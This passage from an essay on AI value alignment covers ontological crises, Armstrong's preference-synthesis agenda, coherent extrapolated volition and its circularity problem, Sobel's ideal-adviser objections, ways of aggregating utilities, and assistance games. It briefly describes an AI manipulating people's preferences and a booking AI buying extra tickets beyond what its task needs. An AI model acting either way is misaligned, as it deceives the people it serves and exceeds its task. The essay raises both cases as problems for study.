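To find φ, a program also looks for a second map in the opposite direction, and adjusts both until each model can stand in for the other as well as possible. If the program translates a new state into the old model, predicts the effect of an action there and translates the result back, the answer should be close to what the new model predicts directly. The two models should also make similar predictions about what the agent would see. The program measures the differences by Kullback–Leibler divergence and searches for the maps that minimize their sum.

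De Blanc tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. The table shows the best map from ten runs of the program. The last column gives the calculated result if the agent had instead wanted to stand on the third of the original four squares.

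| New square | Old counterpart | Utility if the goal was the right end | Utility if the goal was old square 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The method keeps the original goal at the right end of the corridor, as most people would expect. It preserves the role that each state plays in the agent's predictions. If the program translates one of the two middle squares of the old corridor into the new model and back, it gets the same square about 85% of the time.

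The map from old states to new ones doesn't preserve the reasons for valuing a state. An agent that wanted to stand on old square 3 would now go to new square 4. That is right if the old square mattered because it was one step from the right end. If it mattered because it was two steps from the left end, the agent should go to new square 3. The old utility function doesn't include the reason, so the map can't use it.

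Averaging causes another problem, since no new state can score higher than the best old state or lower than the worst. If an AI's new model included a kind of suffering far worse than anything in the old one, the map would still score it no lower than the worst old state.

De Blanc called the method ad hoc. It handles only models with a finite number of states, and takes too much computation for large ones. He left open how to handle continuous models or changes in the agent's sensors. He also raised the case where only some states in a single model have utilities and the agent has to generalise to the rest, which is Ines's situation even if physics never changes.

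People have been through such changes themselves. In *Ontological crisis in humans* (2012), the computer engineer Wei Dai suggested that they keep their old picture of the world and the values that go with it, without translating those values, and use the new physics only for certain predictions. Someone who learns that a table is mostly empty space still puts a cup on it. Dai thought we had little idea how to do the full translation, which an AI would need if it planned entirely in terms of the new physics.

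### Armstrong's procedure

In 2019 Armstrong published a research agenda for building a person's utility function from the limited comparisons the person does make, which he called partial preferences. In the Future of Life Institute interview *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), he gave the example of someone who would like to take a friend to the cinema. The person's mental model contains the film, themselves and the friend, and almost everything else in the universe could be different without affecting the preference.

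The agenda's main normative assumption is that preferences are the judgements people make inside their mental models. For example, if Ines lies about what she wants, she knows that her words differ from her mental model. Armstrong acknowledged that he had chosen this definition and that nothing in the world forces anyone to accept it.

The AI first has to find the partial preferences, which means working out what patterns in Ines's brain stand for. Armstrong proposed testing this by prediction. For example, a pattern that is said to stand for hunger should predict that she will soon eat. Ines has only a few mental models in mind at any moment, so the AI would also work out how she would answer short hypothetical questions. Long questions could steer her towards an answer or create a new preference. Armstrong would give less weight to her answers about unfamiliar situations, such as heaven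 or conscious plants.

The AI then groups similar partial preferences and extends each group to all possible worlds. A fear of being mugged might become a dislike of violence and theft wherever they occur. Some concepts don't extend well. It's hard to say, for example, what "natural" would mean in a world that people had completely redesigned. But people who prefer natural products usually think of them as healthy, traditional and non-polluting. Armstrong called such associations a web of connotations, and they may still apply in worlds where the word itself doesn't.

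### Adding up conflicting preferences

Ines's extended preferences will often conflict. Armstrong's first idea was to put each one on a common scale, multiply it by a weight for how strongly she holds it, and add up the results. Suppose she has two preferences, one about her career and one about being near her family. Of her three options, taking the post abroad scores 1 for career and 0 for family, staying at home scores 0 and 1, and working abroad for half of each year scores 0.6 for both.

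| Career weight | Family weight | Post abroad | Stay at home | Half-year abroad | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.8 | Stay |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.2 | Half-year |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.8 | Post |

Armstrong expected such sums to produce compromises naturally, because people's preferences are rarely complete opposites. But whether they do depends on the options. If the half-year arrangement scored 0.45 for both career and family, it would lose whatever the weights were.

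The result also depends on where the scales end. The family scale above runs from the post abroad to staying at home. Once the function has to cover every possible world, the scale must include much worse cases, such as Ines never seeing her family again. Suppose that case becomes the new zero, so that the post scores 0.8 for family, the half-year arrangement 0.92 and staying at home 1. With equal weights, the post now wins with 1.8, against 1.52 for the half-year arrangement and 1 for staying at home, even though Ines hasn't changed her mind about anything.

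Armstrong abandoned simple addition for other reasons, which he explained in *Toy model piece 5 combining partial preferences*. Suppose Ines is choosing between five flats, A to E. She prefers A to B, A to C, and B to each of C, D and E, all with a weight of 1. If each preference adds half a point to the better flat and takes half a point from the worse one, A and B both score 1, even though she prefers A to B. They tie only because she compared B with three worse flats and A with just two, one of which was B itself.

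His replacement treats each weight as a target for the distance between two outcomes. If partial preference *i* ranks outcome Hᵢ above outcome Gᵢ with weight wᵢ, the AI chooses the utility function U that minimises

Σ wᵢ × (U(Hᵢ) − U(Gᵢ) − wᵢ)²

A strong preference therefore sets a large target gap and also counts for more when the targets conflict. For the five flats, this puts A at 2/3, B at 0, C at −2/3, and D and E at −1. If one of Ines's mental models ranks the post above staying at home with a weight of 3, and another ranks staying at home above the post with a weight of 2, the post is ahead by 3 − 2 = 1. If the second weight rises to 4, staying at home is ahead by 1.

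Some outcomes are not linked by any comparison, even an indirect one. Armstrong's rule sorts outcomes into groups linked by comparisons and gives every group the same average utility. When a reader asked why, he answered that there was no information to tell the groups apart. But this makes the result depend on which outcomes a person thinks about. Suppose Ines has ranked three ordinary lives and, separately, three lives as a computer simulation, with a gap of 1 between neighbours. Each group then scores 1, 0 and −1. If she imagines a fourth simulated life that is 4 worse than the third, that group's average falls to −1.25, so the rule adds 1.25 to each of its scores to bring the average back to 0. Because she imagined a terrible simulated life, the best one now scores 2.25, which is higher than any ordinary life.

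A commenter on *Toy model piece 1 partial preferences revisited* had found a similar effect in an earlier version of the rule. Adding two near-copies of a world, each with one atom moved, reversed the ranking of two other worlds. The commenter concluded that the designer would have to describe worlds in about the same amount of detail everywhere.

### Preferences about preferences

People also have preferences about their preferences, which Armstrong called meta-preferences. Ines might wish she cared less about her career. In his procedure, a meta-preference raises or lowers the weights of the preferences it concerns, and the AI then combines the preferences again. If this wish has a weight of 1 and lowers her career weight from 2 to 1, the best option in the table above changes from the post to the half-year arrangement.

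Armstrong worked through a longer example in *Full toy model for preference learning*. A robot sorts red cubes and blue eggs from a conveyor belt into bins. The procedure gives correct sorting a value of 10.46 for a cube and 8.60 for an egg. The robot also has a meta-preference, with a weight of 1, for treating the two alike. This moves the values closer together, to about 9.8 and 9.2.

The first result also gave an egg at the start of the belt a value 2 higher than one on the floor, which Armstrong admitted was odd. The averaging rule produced this difference because the robot had no preference between an egg on the belt and one on the floor. Armstrong had given the robot a second meta-preference, that only the bins should matter, and this removed the belt from the final function. But a real person may not have a suitable meta-preference for every such oddity.

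Armstrong treated preferences about what kind of person to be differently. Ines may want people to understand black holes and also want to understand them herself. Armstrong thought the second kind of preference was more fragile, and suggested combining such preferences with a smoothed minimum instead of a sum, so that success on one can't fully make up for failure on another. A person can also have preferences about the procedure itself, such as wanting it to favour simple values.

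Many people would reject any values that a machine told them they had, simply because the machine said so, and this preference remains a problem. Armstrong suggested involving people in building the function. He thought that if everyone were confident the function was safe, they might even want the AI to subtly manipulate people's preferences towards it. A reader replied that people who discovered the manipulation would trust the AI less.

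Armstrong aimed for a function that was adequate and avoided disasters, not an elegant or idealised one. It should correct factual errors, like Fred's about the boxes, but if Ines is selfish, her function will be selfish too. He thought the whole approach would have failed if a small change to the procedure ever led to a disaster. The simulated lives above suggest that this test is hard to pass.

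He chose a utility function as the final product because he thought other kinds of preferences were more likely to drift uncontrollably. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that no such function can exist, because people's ways of judging good and bad evolved at different times and respond to different contexts. Dependence on context alone doesn't rule out a utility function, as the trivial function for the Allais choices showed, though Armstrong conceded in the interview that building the function might lose something in practice. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) objects to an earlier step, using preferences as the basis for AI alignment at all.

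### Which systems are conscious

Armstrong said in the interview that people's values are contradictory, changeable, manipulable and underdefined, and that only the last is really hard to deal with. He imagined a species bred to be slaves, whose members don't enjoy slavery but strongly want to be slaves. People object to slavery on the assumptions that it is forced on its victims and that people mostly enjoy getting what they want. Neither assumption holds here, so existing preferences give no clear answer.

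The agenda nevertheless suggested that standard machine learning should already be able to extend partial preferences to all possible worlds. Dai objected that he had partial preferences in favour of positive conscious experiences but no idea how to extend them. To do so, he would need to be able to tell whether any given physical system contained a mind having such an experience. He considered this a very hard philosophical problem, and couldn't see how standard machine learning would solve it.

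Suppose Ines wants there to be more happiness in the world. One utility function counts happiness only in living brains, and another also counts it in computer simulations of brains. Both fit every preference she has about the people and animals around her. But if an AI could replace a city of a million people with computers running a billion happy simulated minds, the second function might rank the computers above the city, while the first would count no happiness in them. Asking Ines more questions may not help, because she doesn't know whether the simulations would be conscious.

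The same question came up in the discussion of the two pills. A commenter pointed out that if the hallucinated friend were indistinguishable from the real one, he might be just as conscious, and pill B would then be more than a comforting illusion. Even if we knew that a system was conscious, we still wouldn't know how much its experiences matter. The Global Priorities Institute's *Mind and Value Research Agenda* lists as open questions whether equally intense pains can be conscious to different degrees, and whether this affects how bad they are.

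Armstrong agreed that machine learning couldn't do this yet, but thought Dai had placed the problem at the wrong step. He wanted to solve it earlier, when the AI uses Ines's web of connotations to work out what her concepts refer to. His robot shows how this might work. It meets a purple object with twenty flat faces. The colour is exactly between red and blue, so the robot turns to the next strongest connotation, the sharpness of the edges, and treats the object as more like a cube. Armstrong noted that a robot with different connotations might treat it as an egg.

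This is reasonable for a sorting robot, because nothing about the purple object makes one answer correct, and for a concept like "cinema", which Armstrong discussed in the interview. For consciousness, the reply works only if being conscious is nothing more than fitting enough of the concept's connotations. A simulated brain might talk about its feelings but have no body, so Ines's associations might favour either answer. If she cares whether anybody is really feeling something, an answer based on her associations could be wrong about that.

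Armstrong's more cautious reply was to avoid situations where people's moral categories break down, because he thought great harm was more likely than great benefit there. An AI following this advice would leave the city alone. This seems sensible, but it gives up whatever would have been valuable in the strange worlds and requires the AI to recognise when a category is breaking down.

Dai suggested studying how people extend their concepts through philosophical reasoning, then teaching an AI to do the same. He has since become more pessimistic. In a later forum comment, he said he expected the transition to advanced AI to happen while most of these philosophical problems were still far from solved.

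### Carrying a concept into a new model

Armstrong later worked directly on concepts. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), he used "model splintering" to mean a model or its concepts breaking down, and "concept extrapolation" to mean extending a concept into the new model. For example, physicists once explained light with an invisible substance called the ether. When they gave it up, they found a new framework and carried over results that had depended on the ether. Relativity also slightly changed the meaning of energy, but the new concept clearly continues the old one.

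These examples are encouraging because they show that people can extend concepts successfully. But physicists could test the new concept of energy with experiments. If an AI extends "happiness" to simulated minds, testing its predictions won't show whether it has extended the value correctly, because both functions in Ines's case are compatible with the same predictions.

The AI also has its own model. One reader of Armstrong's agenda pointed out that the AI must both work out what Ines's concepts refer to and express them in terms of the concepts it has learned. Another reader asked what the utility function takes as its input, since the procedure fixes the function at the start but the AI keeps learning about the world. This is de Blanc's problem again, except that the old model is a human brain.

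A third reader thought there were no "actual preferences" in Ines for the AI to check its answer against. On this view, her preferences exist only relative to some model of her, and the AI should try to model her as she would want. Armstrong partly agreed, and said this was one reason he wrote of constructing the function instead of learning it. *New year, new research agenda post* takes up the same idea and aims for a principled way of modelling people that includes their preferences about how an AI should model them. Ines has probably never considered how she wants an AI to model her, so the AI may first have to work out what she would say if she had.

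## Whether extrapolation removes the problem or assumes it solved

CEV is based on what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer, so perhaps their present preferences don't need to form a utility function. That depends on what the AI extrapolates. It could extract a utility function from Ines as she is now and work out how better information would change it. Or it could model her whole way of deciding, including her confusions, extrapolate that, and look for a utility function only in what she would end up wanting.

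### Two readings of the 2004 text

Nobody knows how to extract a person's utility function, so CEV fails at its first step if the AI has to do that before extrapolating. The AI can start without a utility function if it extrapolates Ines's way of deciding instead.

People have understood the proposal both ways. In the comments on *Interpersonal and intrapersonal utility comparisons*, a LessWrong post, one person said that each individual's CEV has the same structure as a utility function and that the AI would add these together. Another replied that CEV is a single function extrapolated from humanity as a whole.

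The 2004 essay mostly supports extrapolating a person's whole way of deciding. Yudkowsky wrote there that "Human psychology doesn't run on utility functions", and his AI starts from a readout or model of Fred's brain. His example of the two boxes fits either reading, since he gave several accounts of what is wrong with handing Fred box A. In one, Fred wanted "the box containing the diamond" and asked for A only because he guessed the diamond was there. To say that, the AI has to find a value in Fred's mind and separate it from a belief. In another, Fred would have chosen box B if he had known where the diamond was, so the AI only has to predict what a better-informed Fred would choose.

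The essay also introduces three rough measures of how an extrapolation can go wrong, which Yudkowsky called ad hoc.

- Spread is unpredictability. The AI may be able to say only that Fred has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow.
- Muddle is self-contradiction. Fred might not want a banana if he got one, but complain if he didn't.
- Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to Fred as he is now. He might agree at once, or only after years of education, or he might find the result incomprehensible.

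Muddle is a useful measure only if the AI is modelling someone who can contradict himself, so an AI that had already extracted a consistent utility function would have no use for it. Yudkowsky also measured distance from Fred's actual decision rather than from a utility function.

The three measures limit what the AI may do. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. Yudkowsky thought the AI shouldn't fill people's lives with cheesecake on that basis, but probably should stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes.

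Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* also describes extrapolating people's "current decision-making process". But in a comment on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, another LessWrong post, Yudkowsky described a method that is closer to extracting values first. The AI builds an accurate model of how a person decides, separates the person's basic values from their factual beliefs, replaces those beliefs with its own, and runs the model again. If the person was about to drink bleach, thinking it was water, the rerun model would choose water.

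That separation is easy in the bleach case, but it can be hard for other choices. Suppose Ines won't fly. Correcting her figure for the risk of a crash will change her mind if she avoids planes only because she overestimates it, but no fact will change her mind if she just hates flying. Or perhaps her fear of planes makes her believe they are dangerous, and the fear would remain after she learned the figures. An AI that replaced her belief would still have to decide what to do with the fear. Yudkowsky acknowledged that getting a coherent utility function out of a messy model of a person would take more than supplying knowledge or running the model forward in time.

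### What reflection could repair

Even so, extrapolating the whole person gives the AI a way to deal with inconsistency. In an example from Arbital, someone prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. No utility function over toppings fits these preferences. But the AI could predict what the person would ask for after learning their preferences were circular. If the answer depended heavily on how somebody explained this to them, the AI could give them whatever they would pick if offered all three, or whatever they would most enjoy. It could also leave the choice to them and only make sure the pizza wasn't poisonous.

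Any of these would be a reasonable way to help with dinner. But they could put different toppings first, so an AI that needed a ranking would still have to choose between them.

In experiments such as Nielsen and Rehbeck's, reflection repaired some inconsistencies but left many others. The subjects reflected only briefly, whereas Yudkowsky imagined decades of growing up, so we can't infer much about what longer reflection would do. He thought it could make people either more predictable or less. For example, someone who can't choose between Detroit and Salt Lake City might predictably move to Australia if they became a nicer person. But someone who doesn't know what kind of person to become may be unable to settle hundreds of smaller questions.

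If one way of extrapolating produced no coherent answer, Yudkowsky would let the designers try others, varying how far they extrapolated and the order in which the AI considered its questions. He wanted them to try very few, and perhaps to have somebody check the result. According to Arbital, if they tried a dozen, the version that finally passed would probably be the first whose remaining flaws nobody could see.

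Extrapolation might also do the interpreting. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "indirect normativity" for strategies in which designers specify how to find out what is valuable instead of listing valuable things. Yudkowsky compared this to chess. Telling a program to make good moves is useless, because it can't compute "good". But it can approximate a definition of "good" based on winning positions and the opponent's possible replies, even if no computer could work it out exactly.

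Suppose we tell an AI to maximise whatever utility function Ines would write down after a thousand years of healthy, comfortable study, with any books and company she wanted. The AI would only have to predict what she would write. It wouldn't have to decide whether she was mistaken to eat doughnuts, or whether simulated minds are conscious, because she would decide.

This is an advantage. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that many combinations of a planner and a reward function fit everything a person would do, but they all predict that Ines would write the same thing. The ambiguity that prevents an AI from inferring her values from her behaviour doesn't prevent it from predicting her behaviour. The prediction may be impossibly difficult, but it has a correct answer once somebody has fixed the conditions under which she reflects.

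### The circularity argument

Somebody has to specify those conditions, and critics can argue that this requires the knowledge extrapolation was supposed to provide. The argument has five premises.

1. Ines's way of deciding mixes her values with her errors, and her behaviour doesn't show which is which.
2. A good extrapolation keeps her values and removes her errors.
3. Its designer therefore has to decide which changes to Ines remove an error and which replace a value.
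4. If the designer decides, the result depends on the designer's values. If Ines decides as she is now, it depends on her errors. If an improved Ines decides, the designer must already know what counts as an improvement.
5. Whatever the improved Ines concludes is more behaviour, which somebody must interpret as a ranking of worlds.

It follows that extrapolation can't separate values from errors unless somebody has already done at least part of the separating.

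The planner–reward result supports the first premise. A defender of CEV could answer the second that the AI doesn't need to recognise errors one by one. It could give Ines true information and plenty of time, and let her correct herself. Fred only needs to look inside the boxes.

But then the designer has to choose what information and kinds of thinking to allow. Arbital acknowledges that even "know more" seems value-laden. Its account of extrapolation includes hearing more arguments, but a list of everything that would change a person's mind might include rotating spirals that in effect hack the brain. The AI therefore needs a way to tell valid arguments from ones that merely change minds. The account also includes greater self-control, which Arbital notes raises the question of which parts of a person should control the others. For example, the designer would have to decide whether Ines's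 intention to diet should override what she chooses to eat at breakfast.

Experience raises the same difficulty. Taking heroin would teach Ines what addiction is like, but it might also make her want heroin above everything else. Yudkowsky said he wouldn't want an AI to give him heroin on the grounds that an addicted version of him would approve. He wanted to judge such experiences by his current values, without taking on the desires that came with them. Most people would agree, but this treats his current aversion to heroin as a value and the addict's desire for it as an effect of the drug that should be discounted.

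The fourth premise is the most disputed. Dolores, in *Brief Question about FAI approaches*, suggested that the AI model people as they are now and let each model veto any future version that it didn't accept as a continuation of itself. This would stop the AI from turning people into barely conscious creatures that report perfect happiness. A commenter replied that a racist could also veto a version of himself who was no longer racist. The commenter had already pointed out that telling good preferences from bad ones was the problem they were trying to solve.

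Yudkowsky agreed that we can't define a quality by asking what definition we would choose if we had more of it. He proposed working in stages instead, which he compared to climbing a mountain from the foothills of one's current self. We first ask how Ines would define wisdom if she knew more and thought faster, then what definition that wiser Ines would choose, and so on. Each stage uses only the judgement of the one before, so the definition isn't circular.

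This reply rebuts the claim that extrapolation is strictly circular, but the result still depends on the starting point, because the designer chooses what "knew more" and "thought faster" mean at the first stage. Yudkowsky also acknowledged that different starting definitions might lead to different results, each stable by its own standards.

A toy example shows how this could happen. Suppose Ines gives her career a weight between 0 and 1, and her family gets the rest. At each stage, the AI asks the latest version of her what weight she would prefer. If every version wants to be twice as far from an even split, a career weight of 0.55 becomes 0.6, then 0.7, 0.9 and finally 1, the maximum. A weight of 0.45 becomes 0.4, then 0.3, 0.1 and 0. A small difference at the start has led to opposite values, and Ines is content with them in either case. If every version instead wants to be half as far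 from an even split, both starting points approach 0.5. Nobody knows which pattern is closer to real reflection, or whether real reflection follows any such pattern.

Yudkowsky wasn't worried that extrapolation might have several endpoints, as long as all of them were good places to live. But that condition uses a standard of goodness from outside the extrapolation.

He had a better answer to the fifth premise. His AI would work out what code humanity would want it to run, so the answer could already be in a form that a machine can follow. If the improved Ines writes out a full utility function, the machine can execute it without interpreting her psychology any further. But she might not write one, because she still can't compare some worlds or because she wants a different kind of machine. The second reading of CEV allows this, so designers can't count on getting a utility function from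 it.

Another question is why we should trust the improved Ines. Loeb (1995) uses the term "epistemic intuition" for the view that people's fully informed motivations are better than their uninformed ones. The philosopher David Enoch, quoted in *Against utilitarianism*, asks what could justify this intuition. We keep a watch's battery charged so that the watch shows the right time, which doesn't depend on the watch. If the right time were defined as whatever the watch showed, we would have no such reason to charge it. Similarly, if "good for Ines" simply means "what the improved Ines would choose", it's unclear why one set of conditions for improving her is better than another.

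*Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* presents CEV as a method for finding out what people value, not a definition of value. A designer could reply with this view, which restores the reason to choose the conditions carefully, but would then have to explain why reflection under those conditions would find the right answer.

The circularity argument shows that CEV needs normative assumptions, but not that they are as hard to find as a complete list of values. In an example from Arbital, two physicists disagree about the electron's mass by a factor of a million but agree that experiments should settle it. Similarly, people who disagree about Ines's breakfast might agree that she should think about it when she is sober, rested and well informed. The analogy is weaker for questions about the whole future, because experiments have a long record of settling disagreements in physics, and long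 reflection has no comparable record in ethics.

### Sobel's objections to the fully informed adviser

Philosophers had studied a similar idea long before CEV, as a theory of what is good for a person. Rosati (1995) groups versions by Henry Sidgwick, John Rawls, Richard Brandt and Peter Railton under the name "Ideal Advisor" views. They generally hold that the best life for Ines is the one a fully informed version of her would want her to lead. The adviser must want things for the actual Ines rather than for herself, because their needs differ. A fully informed Ines already knows when a film starts, so she has no wish to look it up, but she would advise the actual Ines to do so.

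These views handle cases like the one in Sobel's *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009), where a woman longs to marry her high-school sweetheart without knowing that they are incompatible. Muehlhauser and Helm recommended theories of this kind as a promising approach for machine ethics, but Sobel argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) that the approach is unworkable.

*Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* discusses four of his objections and whether they also apply to CEV. One is that there are too many voices. Ines's outlook changes over her life, so a fully informed version of her at 20 may give different advice from one at 60. Choosing one age seems arbitrary, and combining the advice from different ages requires a rule for trade-offs.

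Two more objections concern how the adviser gets her information. Sobel thought that people can evaluate some lives only by experiencing them, and that experiencing one life can prevent a person from judging another without bias. If so, the same experiences can leave the adviser with different preferences depending on their order. Suppose she has to try a year of luxury and a year in a monastery. She values comfort at 4 to begin with, and solitude at 5 throughout. Luxury adds 4 to the value she places on comfort, and the monastery halves that value. If she tries luxury first, she ends up valuing comfort at (4 + 4)/2 = 4 and prefers solitude. If she tries the monastery first, she ends up valuing comfort at 4/2 + 4 = 6 and prefers comfort.

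The adviser could avoid this by forgetting each life before starting the next and recovering all her memories at the end. Sobel objected that suddenly remembering a life after living many others may be very unlike living it. The adviser might therefore still misjudge that life. He also thought the procedure might drive her insane. Designers could require an adviser who stays sane, but someone who could do so through all this might be too unlike Ines to speak for her.

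Finally, an adviser used to a perfect existence might think the actual Ines so limited that she would be better off dead.

Sobel also had a more general worry, quoted in Murphy (1999), that the limitations full information removes "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value". Ines may treasure a friendship partly because she can't know how a thousand others would have gone. Someone who did know might not be a better judge of the friendship.

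### Replies to Sobel

*Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* answers the first three objections with a parliament, an idea from Bostrom. The AI simulates many versions of Ines, starting at different ages and developing along different paths. Some of these versions become members of the parliament, where they vote and trade votes. No single version has to live every life, so none needs amnesia, and voting settles disagreements. The post acknowledges that no member could compare all the possible lives, that choosing members at random might produce "a vote by the mad", and that detailed simulations might be people with moral claims.

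A commenter asked why a parliament should be acceptable within one person when people don't accept it as a final way to compare the well-being of different people. The worry is justified, because the members have no common scale. Suppose two versions of Ines both rank the post abroad first, her present job second and unemployment last. One thinks the post is twice as far above unemployment as the job is, and the other thinks it is ten times as far. The AI has to choose between her present job and a gamble with a 20% chance of the post and an 80% chance of unemployment. It gives both versions equal weight and sets unemployment at 0.

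| What counts as 1 for both versions | Average value of the job | Average value of the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| The present job | 1 | 1.2 |
| The post abroad | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The gamble wins if the job sets the unit, and the job wins if the post does, although neither version of her has changed her mind. *Interpersonal and intrapersonal utility comparisons*, which gives an example with these numbers, suggests using familiar outcomes to set the unit. That would favour the gamble here, but it doesn't help when most of the outcomes are unfamiliar.

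Other replies accept an imperfect adviser. *Against utilitarianism* argues that Sobel's case fails if the adviser is allowed to be wrong sometimes, since people judge lives imperfectly all the time. It cites Stephen Campbell's thesis, in which the adviser compares lives in pairs and uses a points system to break ties and cycles. Campbell thought the resulting ranking could be accurate without being perfectly precise. In another thesis, Anton Tupa denies that the adviser must adopt the outlook of each life, because one can know what an experience is like without valuing it as the person living that life would. One commenter would let some lives remain incomparable, much as a good definition of baldness leaves some people unclassified.

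These replies seem adequate for a theory of well-being, but they are less reassuring for an AI that would search the whole ranking for the top life. It might find one that scored highly only because the adviser made a mistake. And if some lives remain incomparable, the adviser hasn't produced the complete ranking that a single utility function needs.

Yudkowsky suspected that the adviser recommends death because she judges an ordinary life as a loss from her own position, and people tend to feel losses about twice as strongly as gains. Loss aversion can't be the whole explanation, because death would be an even larger loss. She would favour death only if she counted each ordinary day as a loss and the days after death as nothing. Yudkowsky proposed that the adviser score whole outcomes, using an accurate model of how the actual Ines would experience them. She would then see that an improvement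 could bring Ines great joy. Another commenter thought the adviser should recommend raising Ines to the adviser's level instead of recommending death.

### Combining different people

Even if the AI had a good utility function for every person, it would still need a common scale to add them up. Suppose Ines and her neighbour Tom assign three outcomes the utilities in the first two rows of this table.

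| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Tom | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Sum | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Sum with Tom's numbers multiplied by 1,000 | 0 | 2,001 | 1,003 |
| Sum after giving both the same standard deviation | 0 | 3.25 | 3.63 |

Multiplying Tom's numbers by 1,000 doesn't change his preferences, but it changes the best outcome from Z to Y. Giving everyone's utilities the same standard deviation, a measure of how widely they vary, stops Tom from gaining by choosing larger numbers. But suppose the AI then learns that X is impossible. Both people ranked X last, so this shouldn't matter, yet recalculating without X produces a tie between Y and Z.

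Another method gives each person's worst outcome a 0 and their best a 1. A commenter on Dolores's post tested it by imagining two people who are alike except that one cares greatly whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is odd. Suppose Ines has a twin, Marta, who has this wish. For each of them, everything else they care about spans 10 units from worst to best, and the stars add another 90 for Marta. Rescaling divides Ines's utilities by 10 and Marta's by 100. If both want a flat worth 5 units, it counts as 0.5 for Ines and 0.05 for Marta, so Ines gets it, and she wins almost every other everyday conflict with her sister for the same reason.

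Philosophers call someone whose preferences outweigh everyone else's a utility monster. The commenter first thought the person who cared about stars would become the monster, but later agreed it would be the other person. Another commenter saw little problem, since Marta's worry about the stars would spoil her enjoyment of other things anyway. But a utility function describes what Marta would choose, not necessarily how she feels, so she may enjoy the flat as much as Ines would.

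The commenter who came up with the example suggested setting the scale by a collection of familiar outcomes instead. The twins' everyday preferences would then count equally, but Marta's wish about the stars would count nine times as much as the whole range of her everyday preferences. This makes no difference as long as nobody can change the number of stars, but an AI that could destroy one would have to give her wish more weight than everything that eight people like Ines care about. Before such an AI exists, the twins make the same everyday choices, so watching those choices wouldn't reveal that they need different treatment.

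The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no satisfactory voting method can turn individual rankings into a ranking for society. Eckersley, in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, points out that this theorem may not apply to an AI, because it assumes that different people's preferences can't be compared. But an AI that compares them needs a way to weigh one person's utility against another's, which their separate utility functions don't provide.

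People could negotiate instead of adding up utilities, but the result then depends on what happens if they fail to agree. According to Arbital, the fallback in Bostrom's original parliament is to make a randomly chosen member dictator. Thomas Cederborg pointed out the danger in this, and Yudkowsky accepted the point in a note added in 2023. Suppose 1% of people sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else, and everyone else values a good future at 1 and this hell at −100. The fallback is then worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01 to the other 99%, which is worse than getting nothing. The 1% could therefore demand all the world's resources in return for doing no harm, and the others would be better off accepting.

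## Designs that do without a complete utility function

Yudkowsky came to recommend CEV only to builders who are extremely confident that they can align an AI with a complicated target. On Arbital, he suggested that a project might agree to use it for its second AI. Other researchers have proposed designs that never produce a finished ranking of world-states, or that let the AI start helping before it has one. All of these designs still need some of the same information about people.

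### Limited tasks

Yudkowsky wanted to postpone CEV partly because an AI carrying it out would pursue an open-ended mission on its own, which is harder to make safe than a limited job. Nobody knows how to write a phrase like "know more" directly into code, so the designers might first have to teach an AI to do what people know they mean, and then tell it to carry out CEV. He thought it unlikely that anyone would get all of this right on the first attempt. If very capable AI was 20 years away or less, he preferred a "Task AGI" that would do one fairly simple job and remove the immediate danger, so that people could then turn to CEV with less at stake. In his 2023 note he added that ordinary humans probably shouldn't try to implement CEV at all, however long they deliberated.

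Suppose Ines asks an AI to book her a train to her sister's town. The AI only needs to know what counts as a booked trip and which ways of booking it are unacceptable, such as emptying her savings account. It doesn't need to know how she compares wilderness with museums, or whether she thinks simulated minds are conscious. A limited goal also gives the AI less reason to come into conflict with people. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* notes that people can have preferences about distant places and times, and about resources the AI doesn't need, without the AI expecting a disagreement.

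A narrow subject isn't enough to limit the AI, though. Suppose its utility is 1 if Ines has a valid booking and 0 if she doesn't, and the AI is 99% sure that the booking went through. Buying a second ticket would make it 99.9% sure and raise its expected utility by 0.009, so it buys one. A third ticket would add a little more. The designer could tell it to stop at 99%, or make it count the cost of the tickets.

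Weighing a plan's side effects requires a list of the ones that matter, and that list is part of Ines's utility function. The list is short for a train booking, but it could be very long for the job Yudkowsky had in mind, which would have to change the world enough to remove a global danger.

### Helping someone whose goals are unknown

In *Our Research*, Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley, the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), also acknowledges that no one knows how to turn "be good for humanity" into an optimization problem. Russell and his colleagues proposed that the AI should be uncertain about the human's reward function and learn about it while helping.

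*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game between a human and a robot, which researchers now usually call an assistance game. Both players receive the human's reward, but only the human knows what it is. The robot starts with a set of possible reward functions and a probability for each one, and updates the probabilities as it watches what the human does. If it learns that Ines wants coffee in the morning, it tries to get coffee for her, not for itself.

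Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that Ines acts as if nobody were watching. In an assistance game, she has a reason to teach the robot what she values. In one example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the human first makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose Ines values a paperclip at 0.52 and a staple at 0.48, while the robot's initial estimate allows a paperclip any value from 0 to 1, with a staple worth 1 minus that value.

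| Ines makes | What the robot then makes | Total value to Ines |
|---|---|---|
| 2 paperclips | 90 paperclips | 47.84 |
| 1 paperclip and 1 staple | 50 of each | 51 |

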